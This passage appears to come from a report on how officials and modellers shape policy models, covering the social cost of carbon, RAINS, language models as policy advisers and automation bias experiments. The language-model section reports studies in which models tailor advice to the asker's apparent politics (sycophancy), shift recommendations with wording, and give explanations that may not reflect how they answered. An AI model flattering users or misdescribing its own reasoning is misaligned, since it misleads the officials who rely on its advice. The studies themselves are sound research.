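The social cost of carbon gained its official role in the United States because of a court ruling. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the traffic safety agency had acted arbitrarily by giving no money value to the carbon emissions a fuel economy rule would prevent. Agencies then took their own values from academic studies, ranging from $0 to $159 a tonne, according to *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Two White House offices convened the interagency working group in 2009, partly to make the values consistent.

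The group began with interim values, averaging published results to get $33 a tonne at a discount rate of about 3% and $5 at about 5%. It then picked $19 as a central value because that lay between the two, so no model had produced that figure.

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon published the final values in its *Technical Support Document* (2010). For a tonne emitted in 2010, they were $5 at a discount rate of 5%, $21 at 3% and $35 at 2.5%, each an average across DICE, FUND and PAGE. The group included a fourth value, $65, the 95th percentile of the results at 3%, to represent worse damage than expected.

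The officials chose 3% because it was roughly what savers earned on government bonds after tax, and 5% because it was what savers earned on shares. They chose 2.5% to allow for uncertainty about future interest rates, based on two statistical models that gave 2.2% and 2.8%. The group also used the Ramsey rule to work through the ethical arguments. It concluded that these arguments could support any rate from 1.4% to 3.1%, but that the lower end was hard to justify.

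Officials also chose the probability curve for the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. They compared four curves that all fitted the IPCC's summary of the evidence. The curves differed mainly in the chance of extreme warming, with 95th percentiles between 5.2 and 7.1 degrees. Officials picked the curve with the highest 95th percentile because it was the only one derived from a theory of how the climate responds and because it was closest to earlier studies. They left the rest of each model, including the damage equations, to its developers.

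GAO's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2014) described how the working group operated. The group made its main decisions by consensus, relied on existing models and literature, and disclosed several limitations. Staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran the models, sometimes with help from the developers. No rule required the group to keep records of its proceedings, though participants told GAO that the published document covered every major issue. GAO did not judge the quality of the approach and made no recommendations, but supporters of the estimates titled a web page *Working Group Estimated, GAO Approved*.

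The interim figure of $19 was for 2007. Raising it by the 3% a year that the group assumed, and adjusting for a year's inflation, gives about $21 for 2010, almost exactly the figure that the three models later produced. This may well be chance, and I know of no evidence that anyone steered towards it. But someone who suspected tuning would need to know which combinations of inputs the group tried and rejected, and those records are missing.

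The 2013 revision is better evidence for the modellers' influence. The central figure rose from $21 to $33, although the officials had kept their three inputs the same. The developers had updated their models, for example by revising the damage from rising seas and removing FUND's faulty farm formula. The group adopted the new versions after public commenters urged it to, but the size of the increase came from equations that the officials had not changed.

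### The same models with different instructions

In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates. EPA then ran the same three models but counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%.

| Estimate | Damage counted | Discount rate | Value of a tonne emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working group, 2010 | World | 3% | $26 |
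| Working group, 2016 | World | 3% | $50 |
| EPA, after 2017 | United States | 3% | $7 |
| EPA, after 2017 | United States | 7% | about $1 |
| Interim value, 2021 | World | 3% | $51 |
| EPA, 2023 | World | 2% | $190 |

The dollars are from different years, so small differences mean little. The fall from $50 to $7 comes from the change of scope alone.

Whether to count foreigners' losses is a value judgement that elected officials can reasonably make. The case for leaving them out is that Americans pay for American regulations. The working group had counted them because emissions do harm everywhere and no country can solve the problem alone. If every country counted only its own losses, each would cut emissions too little, even by its own standards.

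EPA defended both changes by citing Circular A-4, the White House's general 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. The circular tells agencies to focus on domestic effects and to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. The Institute for Energy Research, a campaign group, had already criticised the working group for omitting the 7% rate. But the circular lets agencies report foreign effects separately and try a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. White House staff told GAO that the circular left agencies broad latitude, so both administrations could claim to be following it.

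A rule that applies to every regulation looks more like direction than tuning, because nobody wrote it with carbon in mind. But the 2017 order also called for the best available science, and the National Academies had just recommended many improvements to the method. GAO found in 2020 that the government had no plans to act on them. The administration had changed two settings in ways that lowered the figure and left the rest of the method unchanged.

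It also did not change the damage equations, although critics had called them arbitrary for years. Perhaps the two changes had already reduced the figure enough that a third was unnecessary. In any case, even officials hostile to the estimate relied on the modellers to determine how much harm a degree of warming does.

### A new method and then no number

The Biden administration restored the earlier approach in 2021, with an interim value of $51 a tonne. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) replaced the three models with newer components, including three damage estimates that it weighted equally. For emissions in 2020, *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* lists $120 a tonne at a 2.5% discount rate, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%.

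National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) complained that EPA never showed how much each change had contributed, even though the new method assumed far lower emissions. This is a fair complaint, but the published values allow a rough answer. The 2021 interim table gave $76 at 2.5%, and the new method gives $120 at that rate, so the new science and damage estimates raised the figure by nearly 60%. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% accounts for the rest, a factor of about 2.4. (The comparison is not exact, because the new method lets the rate vary with economic growth.)

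EPA's choice of method can reasonably be called direction. The economist Maureen Cropper, who had co-chaired the National Academies' committee, wrote in EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023) that the estimates incorporated all of the committee's short-term recommendations. The committee made those recommendations in 2017, years before anyone could know what number they would lead to. The White House also adopted 2% as its general rate in 2023, citing a fall in long-term interest rates. But an administration that wanted stronger climate rules had more reason to take such advice than one that didn't, and we can't tell from the number alone how much that mattered.

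In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group again. In his order he said the calculation suffered from "logical deficiencies" and politicisation, and told EPA to consider abolishing it. Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House's regulatory office, carried this out that May. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies that the government no longer kept a uniform estimate and that they would need one in "few to none" of their decisions. He said that even where courts required them to count emissions, they should not put a money value on the damage, because the uncertainties were too great.

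Clark listed eight uncertainties. Some, such as future growth and the right discount rate, were ones the working group had acknowledged in 2010 and Pindyck considers fatal to the models. Clark also listed whether emissions are changing the climate at all, which is at odds with the scientific consensus. Uncertainty is also an odd reason to leave the number out, because the damage could be larger or smaller than estimated, and an omitted cost counts as zero in a cost-benefit total. The journalist Lisa Friedman reported that Michael Greenstone, an economist who had helped lead the 2009 group, said "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

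On February 12, 2026, EPA repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, along with all the vehicle standards that depended on it. EPA (2026) put the savings at over $1.3 trillion. Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* notes that the agency published one cost-benefit analysis when it adopted standards in 2024 and another when it rescinded them. EPA's legal argument did not depend on either analysis, because the agency held that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles to address climate change.

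The drafting history looks more like tuning. According to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*, the White House's regulatory office inserted an appendix in the last days of its review that took up 30 of the analysis's 63 pages. EPA later dropped it. E&E News also reported an assumption that counted fuel savings for only two and a half years, though most vehicles burn fuel for much longer. The late insertion suggests that the office reviewing the analysis was also writing it, though it doesn't prove that the figures are wrong.

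By late 2026 the federal government had no official figure for the social cost of carbon, and courts had yet to settle whether EPA could leave climate regulation, as Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* reported. Some states still refer to the measure, including Virginia, whose governor mentioned it in an energy plan published in October, according to *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026). GAO had earlier found nine states that called for using the federal values from before 2017. A state that uses those values also adopts the working group's discount rates and the developers' damage equations, whether or not anyone there has examined them.

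Political officials decided whose losses counted, how to discount them and whether to use the resulting estimate at all. Their decisions moved the estimated cost of emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide from about $1 to $190, which makes it hard to argue that the models determined the policy. Modellers produced the damage estimates throughout, although in 2023 officials chose which ones to use.

### RAINS and the acid rain treaties

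IIASA, the institute whose energy study Keepin criticised, also built a model that its users controlled much more closely. Sulphur from power stations and factories can drift across several borders before it falls as acid rain. In 1985 a group of mostly European countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30% each. A uniform cut was simple to negotiate, but it ignored where the sulphur fell and what it cost to remove. Three years later, in a treaty on nitrogen oxides, governments committed to developing an approach based on how much pollution ecosystems could tolerate.

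RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) made such an approach workable. It linked four kinds of information:

1. **Emissions.** Each country's energy use and pollution controls determine how much it emits.
2. **Transport.** A separate weather-based model gives the share of each country's emissions that lands in each square of a grid covering Europe.
3. **Ecosystem limits.** A critical load is the most acid deposition that a soil or lake can take without long-term harm. Maps show the critical loads in each square.
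4. **Costs.** A curve for each country shows the cost of removing each further tonne, starting with the cheapest measures.

The program searches for the cheapest set of national cuts that keeps deposition in every square within its limit. Suppose a lake must receive 10,000 tonnes less sulphur a year, and that 40% of country A's emissions and 10% of country B's land in it. A would have to cut 25,000 tonnes to protect the lake, and B would have to cut 100,000. If removing a tonne costs $600 in A and $200 in B, the total is $15 million in A and $20 million in B. The program therefore assigns the cut to A, although a tonne costs three times as much to remove there.

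Governments supplied or checked much of the data. National centres drew up the maps of critical loads, and national experts reviewed the energy forecasts and costs for their own countries. This let the experts correct mistakes, but it also gave them an opportunity to tune the figures in their country's favour. If A reported a cost of $900 a tonne, its bill for the lake would rise to $22.5 million and the program would assign the cut to B. A common method for estimating costs made such tuning harder, since an unusually high estimate stood out. Negotiators could also compare RAINS with two rival models, one from Imperial College London and one from the Stockholm Environment Institute.

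Negotiators also set the target. Meeting the critical loads everywhere was impossible even with every available control, so they had to decide how much damage to accept. For the 1994 sulphur protocol, signed in Oslo, they worked from a scenario that closed 60% of the gap between actual deposition and the critical load. A square that received 20 units and could tolerate 10 would come down to 14. No calculation could have settled the choice of 60% over 50% or 70%, and the modellers ran several levels so that governments could see what each would cost.

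In the final protocol, some governments accepted smaller cuts than the model's scenario had assigned them, and others took longer. Britain agreed to cut its emissions by 80% from their 1980 level, but only by 2010. In the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, which covered four pollutants, governments again settled on weaker limits than those in the scenario that had guided the talks.

Tuinstra, Hordijk and Amann (1999), in *Using Computer Models in International Negotiations*, credited the acceptance of RAINS largely to long contact between modellers and negotiators. Hordijk and Amann had both led work on the model, so they were not neutral judges. In *Review of the RAINS Integrated Assessment Model* (2004), outside reviewers for the European Commission found the model suitable for its purpose but criticised its focus on technical controls such as filters and scrubbers. RAINS took each country's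 energy use as given, so it couldn't recommend burning less coal. Leaving out such options can only raise the calculated cost of a target, which may have made governments less ambitious.

Karin Bäckstrand's *What Can Nature Withstand?* (2001) also questioned the critical loads, treating them as a mixture of science and political judgement. People had to decide which kinds of harm mattered and what share of the ecosystems in each map square to protect, even though the resulting map looked like a measurement of what nature can tolerate. Delegates who had argued for months over the 60% had less reason to notice these choices.

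Even so, the evidence that governments made the decisions themselves is stronger here than in any of the climate cases. They had asked for the method and chosen the target, and they rejected results they didn't like. They often did so out of national self-interest, which did not necessarily improve the treaty. The model mainly influenced the form of the agreement, by giving countries a basis for accepting unequal cuts instead of a flat percentage.

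### When the model comes after the decision

*Model-based policymaking or policy-based modelling?* (Süsser et al., 2021) examined energy policy in the European Union and four of its member countries, using documents and 32 interviews. It found that models helped governments set targets and assess the effects of policies. Policymakers also influenced the data, assumptions and scope of studies, and decided how to use the results. In some cases they used models to justify targets or policies they had already settled on.

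Interviews are good evidence that this happens but weak evidence of how often. Officials may not want to admit that a study was for show, and modellers may blame politics for results that embarrass them. Politics is only one pressure on modellers. *Modeling climate change impacts at the science-policy boundary* (Beck, 2017), which draws on interviews with and observation of IAM developers, also discusses technical limits, career considerations and the inertia of earlier versions. An assumption can survive for years because changing it would take a lot of work, even if no official wants it there.

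When a minister has already decided on a policy, the policy doesn't come from the model, and her own review of the model hardly matters. But her parliament may approve the policy because it mistakes the modelling for independent advice. Parliament is then the reviewer that lacks the information it needs, because it can't see the minister's choices. Publishing her instructions to the modellers and the runs she decided not to use would help parliament more than publishing the code.

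Officials can also influence models less deliberately. *Navigating the political* (van Beek et al., 2022), a study of how modellers responded to the 1.5-degree goal, uses the term "political calibration" for the way modellers keep adjusting their work to what policymakers are likely to find relevant. After modelling teams produced pathways that met the goal, the goal looked more achievable and the models became central to the debate.

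A government may ask what it would take to reach a goal, and a modeller can answer honestly even if the answer is close to impossible. It becomes tuning if the modeller keeps relaxing the limits on technology until a solution appears, then presents the result as evidence that the goal is feasible. An outsider may not be able to tell which happened, because a published pathway seldom includes the failed attempts.

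A political goal can also improve a model by exposing what it leaves out. Kaufman and Bataille describe how models long offered little for steelmaking beyond efficiency, electrification and expensive carbon capture, so deep emissions cuts seemed far off. By setting net-zero targets, government officials led modellers to look for more options, without dictating the results. More detailed studies then found other ways to make steel, and often found that using materials better could cut emissions by 25% to 30% at relatively low cost.

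## What a language model decides when it gives policy advice

An integrated assessment model (IAM) won't run until somebody enters a discount rate, but a language model will write a policy memo for an official who has never mentioned one. Suppose an official in a river valley types, "Write a two-page memo recommending how we should reduce flood damage." She hasn't said what counts as damage, which measures the valley could afford, how many years to look ahead or whose losses matter most. The memo will still depend on an answer to each of these questions, though she may not notice.

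The answers can come from several places. The model first learns to predict words from a large body of text, and the developer then adjusts it using people's ratings of its replies or a set of written principles. The developer, or a company that builds on the model, also puts standing instructions that the official usually can't see in front of each conversation. Her own wording also affects the answers, as do search results if the model looks things up. A researcher can show that one of these matters by changing it and asking again. Tracing a sentence in a finished memo to its origin is much harder, so most explanations of where a particular choice came from are educated guesses.

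### Reading the request

"Damage" could mean repair bills, deaths or months spent out of a flooded house. A chatbot can ask which the user means, but it may pick one without asking, and repair bills are the easiest to put in a memo.

Rewording a request without changing its meaning can also change the advice, though less so with more capable models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) put parliamentary motions to several models and paraphrased the instructions. Smaller models sometimes switched between supporting and opposing a motion, while larger ones were highly stable. In earlier tests reviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), larger models were also more stable but remained somewhat sensitive to paraphrase.

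The language of the request can matter more. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave leading models the official booklets for 48 Swiss referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Consistency across the four languages ranged from 50% for Mistral's model to 98% for GPT-5.4.

Models also adapt their answers to the person asking, a tendency called sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires and changed only what the questioner said about themselves. From 30,990 responses, they concluded that such tests partly measure how much a model accommodates the person who seems to be asking. An official who mentions her party may therefore get a memo that suits that party's views.

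### Finding evidence and dropping options

The model relies on whatever its search tool returns or, if it has no search tool, on its training data, which may favour the measures people have written about most. No one could read all the evidence on a large subject. According to *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025), IPCC reports cited about 60% of the climate studies in a major database in the first assessment and about 15% in the sixth. AI can search much more of the evidence, but Al Khourdajie judged that the tools available then couldn't assess the quality of a study or properly weigh conflicting findings. Models have improved since, but the official still can't see from the memo which studies the search missed.

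*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested models on published findings about the effects of policies and found that the models systematically failed on the counter-intuitive ones. Officials most need those findings, since they might have guessed the others. Results are more encouraging when models work from evidence they are given. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations*, Edwards, Edwards and colleagues (2026) had models draft recommendations from reports' conclusions and found that the best models could bring out the key issues and lessons.

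If the official asks whether to build a wall or restore wetlands, she has already chosen the options. If she asks an open question, the model chooses them, and it may not have room in two pages for a third, such as buying out the houses most at risk.

A test of nuclear policy advice suggests how much a fixed menu can exclude. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight models to choose from a short list of actions. They ran every prompt five times on each model and collected about 380,000 responses. They then reran a small sample with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 responses about escalating a crisis and 28 of 72 on other subjects. In arms control, the original menu offered only cooperating or not cooperating, and all 14 responses that chose "None of the above" proposed cooperating on conditions.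 A diplomat would probably have considered that option too, but the main experiment didn't offer it.

### The discount rate in a memo

Suppose the flood wall costs $10 million and would prevent $400,000 of damage a year. The same wall can be a good or a bad investment, depending on two numbers that the official never gave:

| Years counted | Discount rate | Value today of the damage prevented |
|---|---|---|
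| 50 | 2% | $12.6 million |
| 50 | 5% | $7.3 million |
| 20 | 2% | $6.5 million |

Calling the wall poor value for money in a memo amounts to rejecting the first row, even if the model did no calculation and only repeated what people tend to write about expensive walls.

The discount rate behind a language model's advice is also a hidden parameter, but it is harder to inspect than the damage exponent in DICE, which somebody could have shown the official. None of the model's billions of numbers is labelled as the discount rate, and the model may not use a single rate. Researchers can only infer one from its choices.

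*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger sum after a delay of one month to five years. It raised the larger sum in small steps, repeated each question 20 times, and estimated the discount rate that best fitted the answers. All but one model chose consistently enough for a single rate to describe its choices fairly well. For a one-year delay, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's implied rate was lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. An office that upgrades its chatbot may therefore change its adviser's discount rate without anybody deciding to.

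Models also seem more patient than people. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later. By the questionnaire's formula, a payment of $100 in 100 days was worth about $86 today to Claude and Gemini, and about $43 to the human comparison group. However, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested didn't discount later payments in any consistent way. The models and questions differed, so both results may be right. Both studies concern small sums of personal money, and a model might discount the benefits of a flood wall or a carbon tax quite differently.

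Asking a model which discount rate it used doesn't establish that it used the rate it names. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a chatbot explained its answer by saying that it had estimated a discount rate commonly observed in experiments on people. It could have produced that explanation without making any such estimate.

### Whose interests count

If the memo measures flood damage by the value of property, a street of expensive houses will outrank a crowded trailer park. Much of the published work on floods measures damage this way, so a model can learn to do the same without being told to favour the rich.

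Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas, and repeated each request six times. On average, the models gave pensions about 15% of the Spanish budget, compared with an actual European share of 40% to 45%. They gave housing about 9%, compared with an actual 2%. The allocations also differed between models. Of Spain's $390 billion, GPT-4o gave pensions about $31 billion and Claude gave them about $100 billion.

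Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest that the models reflect what people argue about more than what governments pay for. That is plausible, but the request probably also affected the results. It mentioned Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, and its twelve areas included education and the environment, which the figures for actual spending largely leave out. Most pension money is already promised to people. A government might still want to spend less on pensions, but an official who asked for a budget would not expect her approval to break those promises.

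Other tests involve more direct trade-offs between people. *EconEvals* also had models assign work at a company and told them to raise revenue and keep workers' pay equal, but not how to weigh the two goals. Fully equal pay would have reduced revenue by about 30%. Most models balanced the goals fairly consistently, using a weighting that nobody had given them. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had models rank homeless people for help, and the rankings had almost no correlation, or even a negative one, with official scoring systems. The official scores may be unfair, but the people who adopted them can be asked to defend them.

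Political leaning is the best-studied of these hidden preferences. In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025) varied several features of economic policies at once to see which ones models favoured, and found that the models leaned left. Barmettler found the same when he gave 66 models a questionnaire for Swiss voters, but not when eight leading models voted on the 48 referendums. Their average agreement with the Social Democrats was 4 percentage points higher than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

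Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral's model on 40, whether the proposal was progressive or conservative. A strong preference for the status quo would matter a great deal to an official with a new proposal, and a test only for left or right bias would not detect it.

A model's advice also depends on which country is asking. In Jensen and colleagues' test, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 31% of escalation responses when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. An earlier test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), found that models often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Some of these differences may be appropriate, since countries have different military doctrines. In the small sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the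 responses advising China cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

### Stating the odds

The memo might say that the wall has an 80% chance of holding in a severe flood, or that it has a 20% chance of failing. This choice of wording can also influence the model when it reads the official's figures. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal claims, and worded the same probability as a chance of success or a chance of not succeeding. The wording changed the recommendation in 32% of cases.

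Almost none of these changes went from yes to no. Most often, a model's answer was uncertain when the prompt gave the chance of success and no when it gave the chance of failure. In a smaller test, putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced changes from 34% to 7%. These rates may not apply to public policy memos, because the tests used personal decisions and a memo usually contains more than one probability.

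The order of the options also had some effect. When Jensen and colleagues shuffled the two arms control options, Llama chose whichever came second 65% of the time. The order of the memo depends partly on convention, since many memos in the training data probably open with the recommendation. A developer could change the memo's order for every user with one line of standing instructions.

### Simulations that rank policies

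Some researchers use language models to simulate the effects of policies instead of asking the models for a recommendation. *LLM Economist* (2025) had a model play both a varied population of workers and a planner who sets their taxes. The planner chose tax schedules close to those recommended in economic theory.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, ranked combinations of policies against harms from AI, such as political manipulation. For that harm they had 31 possible actions, which gives more than two billion combinations, so a program searched for those with the highest score:

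score = α × harm reduced − β × cost + γ × public support

A language model adjusted to match ordinary people's ratings estimated the harm, experts estimated the cost, and members of the public rated the actions. The program selected only a few cheap and popular actions when the weights were equal, but many when harm had more weight. The weights α, β and γ are value judgements, but here the official can see them and choose her own. The harm score is less transparent. It measures how harmful a scenario seems to people, which may differ from how harmful it would be.

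A simulation can also be convincing without being accurate. *GPS-BENCH* (2026) cites a review in which 15 of 35 simulation studies had been judged only on whether the results seemed plausible. Le, Bui and colleagues built a benchmark that compares predictions with public records of what happened. A model trained on those records predicted who would gain or lose from a policy at least as well as simulations that gave each affected group its own agent.

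In April 2026, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argued that governments shouldn't rely on simulations of whole populations until certain conditions are met. Validation is difficult because nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that no government adopted. Accuracy carries its own risk, since a simulation of how immigrants respond to policy could improve services for them or help a hostile government drive them out. Luo and colleagues set three preconditions:

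- Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. Their developers should check them against what those communities report, since the historical data may itself reflect discrimination.
- Don't simulate people without their participation. They should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes, and be able to contest the interpretation.
- Don't simulate without accountability. The official record should name who made each important choice, somebody independent of the commissioning party should check the results, and the people affected should have a way to challenge them.

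The paper argues for these rules but doesn't test whether they would improve decisions. The third precondition is the most convincing, because it would turn many hidden parameters into choices attributed to someone by name. The first two are more demanding, and Luo and colleagues go further than they need to when they treat any disagreement between the simulation and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People can also be wrong about how they would respond to a policy they haven't experienced.

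Simulations may be easier to justify where users can check them against their own experience. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study with emergency planners, found simulations useful when the planners could compare them with conditions they knew and then change practical things such as staffing and routes.

### Language models and IAMs compared

| | IAM | Language model |
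|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Equations and parameters that a specialist can list | No list, so researchers infer them from the answers |
| Running it again | Same inputs and random draws give the same result | The same request may give a different answer |
| Changing one assumption | Change a number and leave the rest alone | Ask in words, though other parts of the answer may change too |
| Reasons | The calculation that produced the result | More text, which may not describe what produced the answer |
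| Questions from officials | Usually need a specialist | Anyone can ask in plain words |
| The opposite case | New runs, and sometimes new equations | One more request |

Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. In Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán's study, the share DeepSeek assigned to health in Spain ranged from 7% to 24% across the six runs.

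Averages are much steadier than individual answers. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) had a model recommend a party to 6,022 people and then repeated the exercise. The overall shares for each party were nearly identical, but 15% of the people got a different party the second time. Steady averages help a researcher who wants to describe the model, but an official usually asks once and gets one answer. The US working group averaged FUND's random draws before it published a figure. An official could likewise ask a chatbot for twenty memos at almost no cost, but she would need time to read them.

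An integrated assessment model (IAM) makes it easier to isolate an assumption. For example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) reports runs that changed only the discount rate. Analysts can also avoid settling on one discount rate. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) describes a method that uses the whole range of published rates. It measures how far each policy falls short of the best policy for each rate, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

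A language model can also follow a stated assumption. In *EconEvals*, models that were told which interest rate the user wanted generally chose in line with it. The flood official could therefore write "use 2% over 50 years" in her request and remove one hidden parameter. This works only for the assumptions she thinks to state, and the model has more chances to depart from them in a long memo than in a choice between two sums of money.

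The language model has an advantage over DICE when the official doesn't know what to ask. She can ask it why the memo ignored buyouts, what a tenant would object to, or what the strongest case against the wall is, and get an answer within a minute. Very few officials could have questioned DICE this way. If she finds the case against the wall just as convincing as the first memo, she has learned that the first memo's fluency was no reason to accept it. Both memos may still omit the same evidence, since the same model wrote them.

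Developers have replaced or will soon replace all the models used in these tests, so the exact percentages will date quickly. The lack of a list of parameters is a more lasting difference.

### Documented use and suspicion

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) describes drafting as perhaps the policymaking task at which language models are currently most capable. But some of the best-documented government use comes earlier, when officials gather evidence. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each public comment supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses it to sort comments and detect their sentiment. Neither use amounts to recommending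 a rule. Still, if a small business writes that it supports a rule's aim but can't afford to comply, the label on that comment could affect what officials hear about it.

Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, relays a Politico investigation from August in which four congressional staffers said that using AI to draft legislation was becoming routine in the US House. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text, reportedly spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend writing them from scratch. That claim came from an unnamed person who had advised the office on the technology, which is weaker evidence than a count of hours.

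The office prepared more than 30,000 bills in the 2023–2024 Congress. It now has 78 lawyers, and their average experience has fallen by 22% since the 2019–2020 Congress. If the complaint is accurate, these lawyers are catching faults that Kingsland's council missed. But their job is to make the text work as law, and even if they do it perfectly, nobody may have asked whether the chatbot chose a sensible policy.

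Outside the United States, the International Energy Agency launched a chatbot that answers questions about its 2024 *World Energy Outlook*, as Al Khourdajie reports. The IPCC was still planning a workshop in 2025 on whether to use AI in its assessments. That year, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, and the British government used an AI tool to sort responses to a Scottish public consultation. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) tested six models on real bills from the Romanian Senate, but only as research.

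None of this shows that a chatbot chose a national policy. In April 2025, people noticed that when they asked several chatbots for a simple way to set tariffs, the chatbots suggested something close to the formula behind the new US tariffs, which divided the US trade deficit with a country by US imports from that country. Some concluded that the White House had got the formula from a chatbot, but an official could easily have thought of a formula that simple, and the chatbots could have learned it from people who had proposed it before. We would need saved sessions like the ones Kingsland released to know whether the formula came from a chatbot.

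## How people review AI recommendations in experiments

In an experiment, researchers can give some people good advice and similar people bad advice on the same question. This is close to swapping the memo, which nobody can do in a real approval.

### Automation bias, justified trust and selective adherence

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Suppose a program recommends a flood wall on the north bank of a river, but an engineer's report in the same file shows that the water comes over the south bank. An official who approves the north wall anyway is displaying automation bias. If the file held no such report and the program had usually been right, her trust would have been justified even though the recommendation was wrong. To establish automation bias, a researcher therefore has to show both that the reviewer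 approved a wrong recommendation and that she could have known it was wrong.

Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prejudices. An official might accept a program's fraud warnings about immigrants but double-check the same warnings about everyone else. She could override the program often and still treat people unfairly. To detect this, researchers keep the advice and evidence the same and change only the group to which the person being assessed belongs.

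### Experiments before 2025

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) had members of the public predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a computer's risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they couldn't judge how accurate the score was. The score also raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

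Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People followed the prediction no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert, so the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. In a sample of 904 citizens, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction when the teacher belonged to a stereotyped minority. A later experiment with 1,345 civil servants did not find this selective adherence. The civil servants may have been more careful because the experiment took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had helped to wrongly accuse families of benefit fraud.

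Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that requiring oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, so their review was often useful.

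### Professionals with flawed advice

Doctors, like officials, answer for their decisions and can consult other sources. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group chose to consult the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

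Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Three of the six recommendations were sound in both groups, so if the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The errors lowered scores even though the doctors had training and were free to ignore the chatbot. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

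Military cadets did better in a simpler task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

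In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, the public switched to a wrong AI answer in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Those are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

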